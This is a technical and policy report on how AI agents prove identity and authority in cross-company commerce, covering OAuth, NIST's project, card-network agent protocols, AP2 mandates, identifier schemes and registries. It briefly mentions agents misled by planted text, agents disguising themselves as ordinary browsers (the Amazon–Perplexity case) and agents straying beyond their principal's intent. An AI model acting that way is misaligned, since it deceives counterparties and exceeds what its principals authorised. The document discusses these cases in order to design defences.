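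The cascade works only if counterparties check for revocation. A carrier that checks only the freight grant will find a valid signature and an expiry time of 18:00, and may accept a booking at any point in the next three hours. To discover the revocation, it has to follow the chain back to the purchase grant and check on the firm's server whether that grant is still valid.

Short-lived tokens reduce counterparties' need to check whether a grant still stands. The firm's server could give the purchasing agent a new ten-minute token every ten minutes until the grant ends. A token issued at 14:59 would work until 15:09, even if the grant ended in between. But the shipping agent might belong to another company, whose server checks only signatures and expiry times. At 15:08 that server could exchange the token for a ten-minute token of its own, which would work until 15:18. Each further company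 could add almost ten minutes. If no token were allowed to outlast the one it came from, every token in the chain would expire by 15:09.

Revocation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The supplier still holds an order that was within the agent's authority at 14:05, and whether the firm must honour it is a legal question. The supplier should hold the shipment and call the firm. If the owner revoked the grant because she changed her mind, the order was genuine when the agent placed it, but if she revoked it because someone stole the agent's key at noon, the order may be a fraud. A revocation notice should therefore give a reason and the time from which others should distrust the grant. Lists of revoked certificates already have fields for both.

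### Chains that cross company boundaries

Within one company, a single server can issue every token and cancel a whole chain. The laptop order may involve five companies: the firm, the software company that runs its agent, the owner of the shipping agent, the carrier and the supplier. These companies have no shared server. Kalyanasundaram argues that agents working across companies need to carry credentials that each counterparty can verify for itself.

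Token exchange, the existing standard for turning one token into another, only partly solves the problem. A server takes the purchasing agent's token and issues a narrower one for the shipping agent. The new token can list the earlier agents, but under the standard the recipient must base its decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. The server also decides how much to narrow the permission. The supplier therefore sees one server's account of the chain and cannot verify each grant separately, as it could with the two signed grants above.

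Companies would also need a common vocabulary. If the firm's system defines "freight" to include insurance and the carrier's system doesn't, the two systems will give different answers on whether a booking is within the grant. Consent is also easy to lose as one agent calls another, and Kalyanasundaram warns against systems that establish a user's consent at the first call and then assume it for every later agent.

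The Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025 and now under the Linux Foundation, helps agents from different companies identify and connect to each other. Each agent publishes a card that describes its identity, its abilities and how to log in to it, and a recent version adds signatures to these cards. A signed card could help the supplier recognise the shipping company's agent, but it wouldn't show that the laptop firm had hired that agent.

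Product descriptions often don't distinguish proposals from standards. Anyone can submit an individual internet-draft to the IETF, but it has no official standing and expires after six months. An IETF working group may adopt a draft and revise it, sometimes for years, and the result becomes a standard only after wider review and formal publication. A supplier whose software vendor promises support for "the IETF standard for agents" should ask which document the vendor means. The table lists the main building blocks and, for those still in development, their status as NIST described it in 2026.

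| Specification | Use in the laptop order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives the agent access without a password | IETF standard, 2012 |
| OpenID Connect | Identifies the person who logged in | OpenID Foundation standard, 2014 |
| Token exchange | Turns a purchasing token into a freight token | IETF standard, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | States the amount and supplier | IETF standard, 2023 |
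| DPoP | Ties a token to the agent's key | IETF standard, 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | Combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice | Draft in February |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the permission through a chain of services | In development in August |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's login service approve one application's access to another | Emerging in August |
| WIMSE | Identifies running programs across different systems | Emerging in August |

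The newer work won't necessarily help two strangers trade. Transaction Tokens are meant for services within one trusted domain, and the identity assertion grant relies on a login service that both applications already trust. The laptop firm and its supplier share neither a trusted domain nor a login service.

The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, is not a specification. In a reply to a NIST request for information, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) said the identity and access layer that agents depend on is still maturing. The group sees a gap between the detailed results that people and agents expect from this layer and what organisations have put in place.

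### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) uses commercial products to build worked examples of security standards. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's acts to a human's authorization. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of the Identiverse conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

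NIST also asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be permanent or change with each task. SpruceID recommended that an agent keep one identity, tied to its organisation, and receive short-lived permissions for each task. In the laptop case, the supplier could then recognise the same purchasing agent next month without assuming that it still had Monday's permission to spend 40,000 euros.

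The August post drew on the comments and announced another on principles for durable agent design. NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) on 27 October. Both posts are part of a blog series and are not binding. NIST has gone further on the narrower problem of token theft, finalising guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

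The project is still at an early stage. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and offers a summary of the comments. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". NIST plans eventually to publish a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratories. The possible examples in the concept paper are agents that help office staff, analyse security information, or write and deploy software. All three work inside an organisation that can control both the agent and the systems it uses.

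### Do agents need new standards?

In its August post, NIST argues that established identity standards are the foundation for agents, although they will have to evolve. Kalyanasundaram would add a new mechanism only as a last resort, to meet a need that existing tools can't. He works for WSO2, which sells identity software based on these standards. Several of the readers who disputed NIST's view in the post's comments also have products to promote.

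One reader, much like Box Commons, objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Another pointed out that an agent can change tools or pass work to other agents until nobody knows whether it is still doing what its principal intended, even though every authorization was valid. For example, the purchasing agent might find the laptops out of stock and spend 38,000 euros on tablets, which are also office equipment. Both objections describe a real problem, but a new identity standard would have the same problem. Narrower grants would prevent the tablet purchase, and existing standards can express them.

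The company Hushmesh raised an objection more specific to trade between organisations. Whoever accepts an agent also depends on the servers, staff and key management of the organisation that runs it, and these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. Hushmesh wants a new type of identifier that would let others verify them. The supplier may not need this for a direct order. It doesn't inspect how a customer stores its company stamp, because it expects the customer to answer for any order that bears the stamp. The objection is stronger for the shipping agent, whose owner may have no contract with the supplier and may owe it nothing if someone uses a stolen key to send the laptops to the wrong address.

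A firm that wants to let an agent into its own systems has good reason to use existing standards. Published specifications let it give the agent its own identity, a narrow token tied to a key, and an expiry time. Most of the damage from shared passwords comes from not using these tools. In chains across companies, the supplier needs a way to verify every grant and learn promptly when someone revokes one, which token exchange doesn't provide. Engineers could add this to OAuth or build it separately, but it matters more that the firm, the carrier and the supplier all adopt the same method. A trial between companies with no previous relationship would be the best test of either approach, but NIST's project doesn't yet extend to outside agents.

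## What do payment networks and websites check today?

Websites and card networks already receive requests from agents they know nothing about, so they have begun checking these agents even though there is no common standard yet. A website mainly needs to know which company's software is visiting. A card network also needs to know whose card is being used and whether the cardholder agreed to the payment.

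### Signed web requests

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by name and network address. Anyone can copy a name, and the address often belongs to a cloud company that rents it to one customer after another. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a replacement called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, written by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, but it is not yet a standard.

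The company that provides the agent publishes a public key at a web address. Each request carries that address, an identifier for the key, a start and expiry time, and a signature. The website fetches the key on the first visit and stores it for later ones. The company and the website's operator don't need to know of each other beforehand.

A valid signature shows that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. Nobody vets the agent, and an operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new address. A site can still recognise a returning visitor and limit or block its traffic. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, so the laptop supplier would learn which platform sent the order but not which principal.

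The minimum signature has to cover the name of the website and the address of the keys, but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who obtained one signed request to the supplier could attach its signature to a different order on the same site until the signature expired, and the draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours. An order altered from 38,000 to 83,000 euros would still pass the signature check. Agents can add the page and a fingerprint of the contents to the signature, and purchasing agents should do so. Meunier and Major made these additions optional because most automated traffic only reads pages.

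The draft also has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals one, the operator can remove it from the published list, but websites will keep accepting it until their stored copies of the list expire. In the draft's example, a copy lasts one day.

### What the card networks add

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth. The agent signs its requests with a key that the network has registered, and the network hosts the list of keys. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes how Cloudflare checks these requests on a shop's behalf. Cloudflare finds the key, confirms that the signature hasn't expired, and rejects the request if it has seen its single-use number before. It also reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and then verifies the signature.

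These tags differ from the one the current IETF draft requires, and the draft lets a site ignore signatures without the required tag. A shop that implements only the draft might therefore ignore a signature from a Visa-registered agent.

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) presents the signature as proof that the agent has the user's permission. The sample request in Lohe and Allen doesn't prove permission by itself. Its signature covers the site and the page, but no amount, goods or statement from the cardholder, so the shop has only a registered agent's claim that it may pay. Visa handles permission separately through its Visa Intelligent Commerce platform, which uses purchase instructions that the consumer has approved, along with controls in the network. The network can then refuse a payment that breaks a limit the shop never saw.

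A shop can learn more about the principal from the card networks than from Web Bot Auth. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, Visa and Mastercard can both send a signed token that identifies the consumer. The token carries the same single-use number as the request, so a thief can't attach it to a different request. Visa's version may also include an email address, phone number or loyalty number if the consumer consents. This works well for a shop with returning customers. It would help the laptop supplier less, because identifying the person who holds the company card doesn't establish that the company owes 38,000 euros.

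Visa vets the businesses behind the agents. To register a business for payment tokens, Visa requires its legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It also requires either a business number, such as a VAT number, or details of the bank that processes the business's card payments. The software has to pass certification before it can handle real payments. These checks should establish that the business exists and its software works. Registration doesn't require information about the business's owners, although Visa's separate compliance requirements may cover them.

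Birch notes that Mastercard allows only registered agents to transact. They pay with "agentic tokens", substitute card details that show the card issuer that an agent is paying. An agent that logs in to a customer's shop account is not allowed to use the card saved there, because the issuer would mistake the payment for the customer's own. But a shop can apply this rule only to agents it recognises.

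Mastercard is also working with Google on Verifiable Intent, a signed record of who authorised a purchase, what they told the agent to do and what happened. Each party sees only the parts of the record it needs. Mastercard released it as open source in March 2026, and it is still at version 0.1. The record can limit the agent to certain merchants, items and amounts. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, however, such limits don't reflect conditions at the time the agent acts. For example, a permission signed on Monday would still be valid on Tuesday even if the supplier had become insolvent overnight.

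### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts from the principal's permission, which *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides into two signed mandates. The checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the money what it may pay. The shop first signs a statement of the cart and its price, and both mandates contain a fingerprint of that statement.

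If the user is present, she approves the final cart. If she isn't, she approves limits in advance, which AP2 calls an open mandate. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase and presents both mandates. The approval screen must run on ordinary software with no language model, so an agent that has read planted text can propose a bad purchase but can't disguise it on the screen.

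AP2's *Agent Authorization* offers two ways to decide whose signature to accept. In one, an issuer gives the user a credential that she can use with any agent. In the other, the shop trusts the agent's provider to sign only after the user has agreed. The second method is simpler to set up, but every shop has to decide which providers to trust. Neither method necessarily reveals the user's name. A sample request that relies on a user credential gives the recipient the last four digits of a card, the card network and a credential number.

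### One signed purchase, field by field

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a $199 sample purchase under a $200 limit. The agent's provider signs the open mandate, and the agent signs the closed one 13 seconds later. The table leaves out a few technical fields.

| Mandate | Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | kid | A key of the agent's provider | Shows who vouches for the user's consent |
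| Open | amount_range | 0 to 20,000 cents | Caps the payment at $200 |
| Open | allowed_payees | Demo Merchant | Names the only permitted seller |
| Open | reference | A fingerprint | Links the payment limits to the shopping limits |
| Open | cnf | The agent's public key | Stops other agents from using the mandate |
| Open | iat, exp | 02:12:37 and 03:12:37 UTC, 28 April 2026 | Makes the mandate valid for one hour |
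| Closed | transaction_id | A fingerprint | Identifies the cart the shop signed |
| Closed | payee | Demo Merchant | Names the seller |
| Closed | payment_amount | 19,900 cents | States the price, $199 |
| Closed | payment_instrument | A card ending in 4242 | States how the agent will pay |
| Closed | aud | Credential provider | Names the intended recipient |
| Closed | nonce | A random value | Exposes a repeated message |
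| Closed | sd_hash | A fingerprint | Links the purchase to the open mandate |
| Closed | iat | 02:12:50 UTC | States when the agent signed |

The recipient here is the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. It verifies both signatures and compares the purchase with the limits:

- **Amount:** 0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000.
- **Payee:** Demo Merchant is on the list.
- **Time:** 02:12:50 falls within the permitted hour.

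If it meets a limit it doesn't understand, it has to treat the check as failed.

The message contains neither the user's name nor her signature. If she later denies having agreed, the evidence can be traced to the agent's provider, which would have to show what its approval screen showed her. AP2 explains how to combine the mandates with signed receipts as evidence in a dispute, but does not specify how long anyone must keep them.

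The AP2 specification defines the amount limit in whole cents, but an example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read the sample's 20,000 as dollars would allow a hundred times what the user approved. AP2 also forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the recipient rejected the first attempt, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. It would be safer for the credential provider to keep a record of used mandates.

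For the laptops, a checkout mandate could list the acceptable models, and an agent that bought tablets instead would fail the check. The payment mandate has an optional execution date, which could set payment for thirty days later. But the mandate would only authorize the payment, so the supplier would still bear the risk that the account is empty on that date. Version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another, so the shipping agent would need some other proof of authority.

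### What each scheme proves

In the table, "platform" means the company that provides the agent, and "intent" means what the principal asked for.

| Scheme | Platform | Agent | Principal | Authority | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Controls a web address with a matching key | Only if it has its own key | No | No | No |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Registered with Visa | Holds a registered key | Cardholder, if the agent sends a token | Shop sees only "browsing" or "paying" | Not in the signed request |
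| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registered with Mastercard | Holds a registered key | Cardholder, if the agent sends a token | Signed limits, with Verifiable Intent | Signed instructions, with Verifiable Intent |
| AP2 | Named if the provider signs | Holds the key in the mandate | A user agreed, but may be unnamed | Signed limits on amount, payee and time | The cart or items the user approved |

The principal column is the weakest for a supplier who sells on credit. A card payment can work without the buyer's name because the card issuer knows the cardholder. If the laptop firm pays by invoice, no card issuer is involved. Birch similarly argues that the card schemes show that an agent is registered but don't give portable, legally recognised proof of who its principal is and what the principal authorised. A credential like the vLEI could identify the company, alongside a mandate that states the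 agent's limits.

### Pilots between known parties

Visa announced live agent transactions in Europe in July 2026 with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and Mastercard reports that all its European issuers can now accept Agent Pay. These figures show who can take part, not how much agents buy. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots that are closer to the laptop order because they involve companies on both sides.

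In the first pilot, Visa works with BILL, which handles companies' payments, and Billtrust, which serves suppliers. An agent starts the payment of an invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and BILL completes the payment. The pilot is live, but the agent acts only after people at the buying company have chosen the supplier and approved the invoice. In the laptop purchase, the pilot would test only the last step, which comes a month after the risky part.

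The second pilot involved Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed the euro balance in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades to keep it topped up. Kinexys verified the agent and checked each request against a mandate Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it. The first phase, now complete, involved one agent on each side, and later phases will involve more.

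Both pilots avoid the supplier's hardest problem, judging a stranger. Daly reports no payment volumes or dispute rates for either. Dispute rates would be especially useful because a signed mandate is supposed to make disagreements about authority easier to settle.

An agent registered with one payment network may be unknown to another. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa plan to address this with a shared framework covering card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces. They announced their collaboration on 6 September 2026 and will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank, Gordon reports. Developers would not have to register an agent repeatedly, but one network's mistakes would spread to the others, so the framework will need a fast way to withdraw recognition.

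### Agents that do not declare themselves

All these schemes depend on the agent identifying itself. An agent that works inside the user's own browser sends the same cookies and device signals as the user, so the shop sees an ordinary logged-in customer. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the visitor is a person, a program or someone trying to hide.

The AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents in 2025, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. Only a minority published the stable names and addresses that a website would need to recognise them. The survey gave each agent equal weight, regardless of how widely it was used. Forter's order data reflects usage better, and showed that most agent orders were going through ordinary checkout pages by late November. But Forter can count only the agents it detects,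 so its data leaves out the best-disguised ones.

Developers have mixed incentives to declare their agents. Lev Brodsky, the technology chief of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks like fraud to existing systems, even though it is routine for an agent. A recognised signature could prevent that false alarm, but it could also make the agent easier to block.

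The second possibility is at the centre of a lawsuit that Amazon brought against the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept returning after Amazon objected. Perplexity answered that the agent acts for the customer and has the customer's permissions. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found that Comet probably had the customer's permission to enter the account but lacked Amazon's, and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

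If the judge's reasoning prevails, a principal's signed delegation won't be enough to give an agent access to a shop that doesn't want it. That would protect shops from software they haven't agreed to serve. It would also let a large shop exclude agents that compare its prices with a rival's, and give developers of such agents a reason to hide them.

### Limits on the action

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, assumes that shops will often be unable to tell. Loosemore would check an agent's credentials when it presents them. For any consequential action, he would also require a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

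The laptop supplier could adopt most of this without any new technology. On a 38,000-euro order, it could limit a new customer's credit to 5,000 euros and ask for the other 33,000 in advance. A thief could then take only 5,000 euros' worth of laptops on credit, whether a person or a program filled in the form. An honest firm would also lose most of the credit it wanted, but the supplier could lift the limit after calling the firm on an independently verified number.

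The confirmation should go through a separate channel such as the owner's phone, because an agent that reads her email could answer the message itself. An order for goods is also harder to undo than a booking, so the supplier should allow time for cancellation before shipping.

These limits should apply to declared and undeclared agents alike, because a shop that limited only declared agents would reward agents for not declaring themselves. Loosemore's diagram for declared agents includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which is sensible for a channel built for agents. On an ordinary checkout page, the same rule would also turn away people.

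Loosemore wrote mainly about agents acting for individuals, and he is unsure whether methods from payments will work for benefits, health or housing. Limits on single actions also do little to reduce the total number of actions. He cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. The objections came from real people and each one may have been legitimate, so a cap or a confirmation step would not have reduced the municipality's workload much.

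### Do the networks' lists shut out small developers?

A list of approved agents can become a barrier if shops admit only the agents on it. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. An honest agent from a two-person company could sign every request correctly and still be blocked because it isn't on either list.

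Web Bot Auth doesn't require such a list. Any developer who can publish a file on a website can use it, and the developer keeps control of the keys. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that agents also publish a card with their identity, purpose and expected request rate. A site could read the card and make its own decision. But a card is only the agent's description of itself, and a small shop doesn't have the time or means to investigate thousands of them. It will probably leave the choice to whoever runs its bot protection.

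The card networks have better reasons to be selective, since their agents handle payment credentials. Visa also lets small developers avoid part of the process by working through an approved intermediary, which holds the Visa identifier and manages certification for several agents. This lowers the cost of entry but makes developers depend on a second company that can refuse them.

The charge is strongest where the same companies write the rules and run the lists. Cloudflare staff helped write both Web Bot Auth drafts, and the company verifies agents for shops that use its network. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, where Mastercard and Visa representatives chair the group developing the payment specifications. Their involvement isn't evidence of unfair treatment, and a standard would have little chance of adoption without the card networks.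 Figures on how many developers apply, how many the networks refuse and how long approval takes would show whether small developers are losing out.

Shops can reduce the harm if they require payment network registration only from agents that pay by card and accept a valid signature from agents that only read prices. The laptop order involves no card, so the supplier has little reason to require registration with Visa and would learn more from a company credential and a phone call.

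## What should an agent identifier name, and who should issue it?

Existing schemes name different things. A Web Bot Auth key belongs to whoever controls a web address, Visa registers the business behind an agent, and a vLEI credential names a company. If the software company starts a second copy of the laptop firm's purchasing agent, none of these schemes determines whether the copy is the same agent. A registry of agents would need a rule for this, because people can only use an entry if they agree on what it refers to.

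### Five candidates

An agent identifier could name any of three layers that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish: the model, the deployed system with its instructions and tools, or the running copy. It could also name the principal, or the session, which is one continuous piece of work and its history. An operator can save a session and reload it elsewhere.

The table shows what would happen to the name in four difficult cases.

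| Identifier names | Agent copied | Model replaced | Two agents merged | Sub-agent that lives for one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Copies share a name | New name | Same name if both used one model | Usually its parent's name |
| Deployed system | Copies share a name | New name | New name | Its parent's name, or another product's |
| Running copy | Each copy has a name | Same name if the process continues | New name | Own name, out of date within a second |
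| Session | Each copy needs a name once their histories differ | Same name if the work continues | New name | Own name, out of date within a second |
| Principal | Same name | Same name | Same name, unless the principals differ | Same name |

The principal's name is the most stable, and it is the one an unpaid supplier needs. But if all of a firm's agents use only the firm's name, nobody outside the firm can block a faulty agent without blocking the rest. A name for each running copy solves this problem but goes out of date fastest. A sub-agent might ask three carriers for prices and disappear before any of them answers. Its name would still be useful in a log if the log also recorded which agent had created it.

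### Identifiers for instances

Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They presented identifiers as an extension of watermarks, which mark only the text, images or audio a model produces. An identifier would also cover what an agent does with outside tools and services.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with an AI system. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if the users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and it comes with attributes such as a description of the system and a list of past incidents.

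They suggest rules for most of the difficult cases:

- A session that a user saves and reloads keeps its identifier, because its history still helps to explain its behavior.
- If a user takes one conversation in two directions, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor.
- A system built from several instances gets a new identifier linked to all of them, since the originals may keep running.
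- A change of model, including further training, changes the system part of the identifier.

Under these rules, two copies of the purchasing agent would count as branches. The links matter most for sub-agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents on several companies' platforms to make scam calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that tracing internet addresses might lead to the same person, though more slowly. Users can also break the links by pasting an old session's text into a new one. And a platform can't detect a system that someone assembles on their own computer from several platforms.

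The rule that a new model requires a new system identifier is more useful to someone who wants to predict an agent's behavior than to someone who wants to be paid. After a change of model, a supplier would see an unfamiliar identifier even though its debtor was the same. It would be simpler for the agent to keep its identifier and for its record to show the date of the change.

### A name in three parts

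One identifier could serve the supplier, the firm and an investigator if it had separate parts for the principal, the agent and the session. The order might carry the laptop firm's company code, followed by "purchasing agent 7" and "session 4183". A copy of the agent would get a new session number but remain agent 7, so spending by both copies could count towards one limit. Switching the agent to a new model would change agent 7's record but not its name.

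If two agents merged, the merged agent would get a new agent number with links to the original two. It should have no authority until a principal grants some. Otherwise it might combine one agent's limit of 40,000 euros with the other's freedom to choose delivery addresses.

The one-second sub-agent would get only a session number, which the firm's own software could assign without contacting a registry. Suppose the software company runs purchasing agents for a thousand clients, each client places 20 orders a day, and each order uses 50 short-lived sub-agents. A registry that listed every sub-agent would gain

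1,000 × 20 × 50 = 1,000,000 entries a day.

A registry that listed only purchasing agents would hold a thousand entries. Chinese standards bodies are working on a similar division, with separate identifiers for an agent package and each of its instances.

An international scientific exchange on AI safety, organised by Singapore in May 2026, led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, "traceable identity", calls for agents to have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. Counterparties should be able to check whom they are dealing with, investigators should be able to attribute actions, and someone should be able to intervene when an agent malfunctions.

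The principle divides the work among several companies. Model developers report important changes to a model, which prompt a new check of the agent's credentials. Agent developers build the system that issues credentials, deployers keep the credentials current, and cloud platforms tie them to a particular environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. This guidance is not binding, and it leaves open who should run a registry that strangers can consult.

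### Reasons to carry an identifier

Identifiers burden operators but mostly benefit others, so Chan and colleagues expect operators to face outside pressure to adopt them. Governments could require banks to ask for identifiers before agents make large transactions. Websites could slow down agents that lack one, or demand one from any visitor who fails a test meant to tell people from programs. Large companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues cite the precedent of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers began warning users about sites that lacked it.

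The comparison with HTTPS is encouraging but too optimistic, because a browser can always detect whether a site uses HTTPS, whereas shops often fail to recognise agents. Pressure works best where the counterparty asks everyone for identification, as a bank does.

The same paper recommended limited trials in areas such as payments, and recommended that agents without identifiers keep some access to services. That caution seems right given the limits the paper describes. An identifier's attributes can be wrong or out of date. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. People can also lend an identifier, or use it to buy something for someone who has none. And if most agents traded only with identified agents, users might have to accept the system's drawbacks to take part.

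In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's identifier from identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They expect online platforms to drive adoption of binding, because customers are more willing to hire an agent when somebody is responsible for its work. They also note that a login token issued by one service can't connect an agent's activity there with its activity elsewhere. A shared identifier could, but it is of little use until many counterparties recognise it.

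### The August 2026 registry proposal

The most complete plan for a shared registry came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026, with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. As Hadfield and colleagues describe it, the laptop order would work as follows:

1. The firm registers its purchasing agent with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to the firm as its principal.
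2. The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which differs for each counterparty so that two suppliers can't match their records by it. Like a licence plate, it means little by itself, but the registry can trace it to a legal person.
3. The agent files a profile with the registry. The profile lists the models it uses, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. It also names the principal, sets out what the agent may do and who approved this, and leaves room for other details, such as the agent's goal.
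4. The supplier decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile, which the agent may allow it to see.
5. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow. It releases some or all of the data through due process of law if the agent has caused harm.

The choice in the fourth step keeps small purchases simple. The laptop supplier could ask for the principal's name and the spending limit, and refuse credit if the agent withheld them. Disclosure from escrow would come too late for the credit decision, but it would help if the firm later denied the order. Confirming only that an identifier exists is the weakest check, because it doesn't show how carefully anyone verified the name on file.

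Hadfield and colleagues worry about agents whose owners conceal their involvement and about AI systems that run without any human principal. Neither kind has a reason to register. A voluntary registry can restrain them only if counterparties refuse to deal with unregistered agents in dangerous activities. The workshop's examples are opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesizing biological materials. Such a rule would be far easier to enforce at a few thousand banks, cloud companies and laboratories than at every web shop.

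The proposal leaves open who would pay for the registry and who would supervise it. If principals pay, they may shop around for the laxest registry, as buyers of shell companies can. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning from the early web. The company sold a seal for websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it advertised. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and a 2009 study found that sites with one were significantly less trustworthy than sites without.

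If counterparties paid for each query instead, a registry would lose business when its answers proved wrong. But a supplier with thin margins might check too rarely. Splitting the fee between the two sides and having outsiders audit how the registry verifies principals would reduce both problems.

### Platforms and governments as issuers

The workshop's registry is still a proposal, but cloud platforms already issue identities to agents. Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud both sell this service, and Google ties each identity to the environment where the agent runs. A platform knows which customer pays for an agent and can shut the agent down quickly. For the laptop order, however, the platform's customer is the software company that operates the agent, so the platform may not know about the laptop firm.

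People who run agents on their own machines have no platform to issue identifiers for them. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for these people, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates to websites. This would prevent large platforms from becoming the only way into the market. But like Web Bot Auth, an automated check typically wouldn't establish which company is behind the agent.

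Governments have begun with their own agents. In August 2026, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system covering agents as well as people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) describes the requirement as a "digital birth certificate". Cossa said federal agencies had no such system and that his office planned to start pilots in the autumn.

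A birth certificate would be a good model for recording who created an agent and when, but not for the rest of the agent's record, which would need regular updates. Cossa's plan is also designed for a network whose owner can refuse entry to any agent without an identity, and no one has that power over trade between companies.

A public register of trading agents could draw on the company register, and a government could punish false entries. It would work less well for foreign trade. If the laptop firm registered its agent in one country, a supplier in another would need a reason to trust that country's register and a way to get a name from it after a dispute.

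### ERC-8004 and its empty entries

Blockchain registries are not tied to any one country because no single company or state controls them. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible networks, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations, and independent checks of their work.

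To register an agent, someone pays a network fee, and the identity registry creates a numbered token. The agent's identifier consists of the network, the registry's address and that number. The token can point to a file stored elsewhere that describes the agent and lists its services. Clients can leave scores in the reputation registry, but an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate that agent. In mid-May, the registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the main networks.

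The identifier leads to a digital wallet, and anybody can create a wallet without giving a name. The owner can also transfer the token, whereas under the Singapore principle, agents should not be able to pass on their credentials. If the purchasing agent presented an ERC-8004 number, the supplier would learn only that a wallet had once paid a fee.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three networks up to 13 May 2026 and checked what was behind each one.

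| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries that never pointed to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Entries with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Weighted by size, only about 7% of the 173,473 entries, or some 12,000, had a valid file that listed at least one service. Even this may overstate the number of working agents, because it relies on what the files declare. Among agents whose files contained usable descriptions, the 50 most common descriptions covered 77%.

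Ownership was also concentrated. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the identities, and 446 bulk transactions had created almost half of them. Some of this concentration is innocent, because platforms register agents for their users. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, later counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks on 3 August. This does not show that the number of identities has doubled since May, because the August count covers more networks and takes its totals from a public registry interface. Its numbers for Ethereum and Base are lower than those in the May study.

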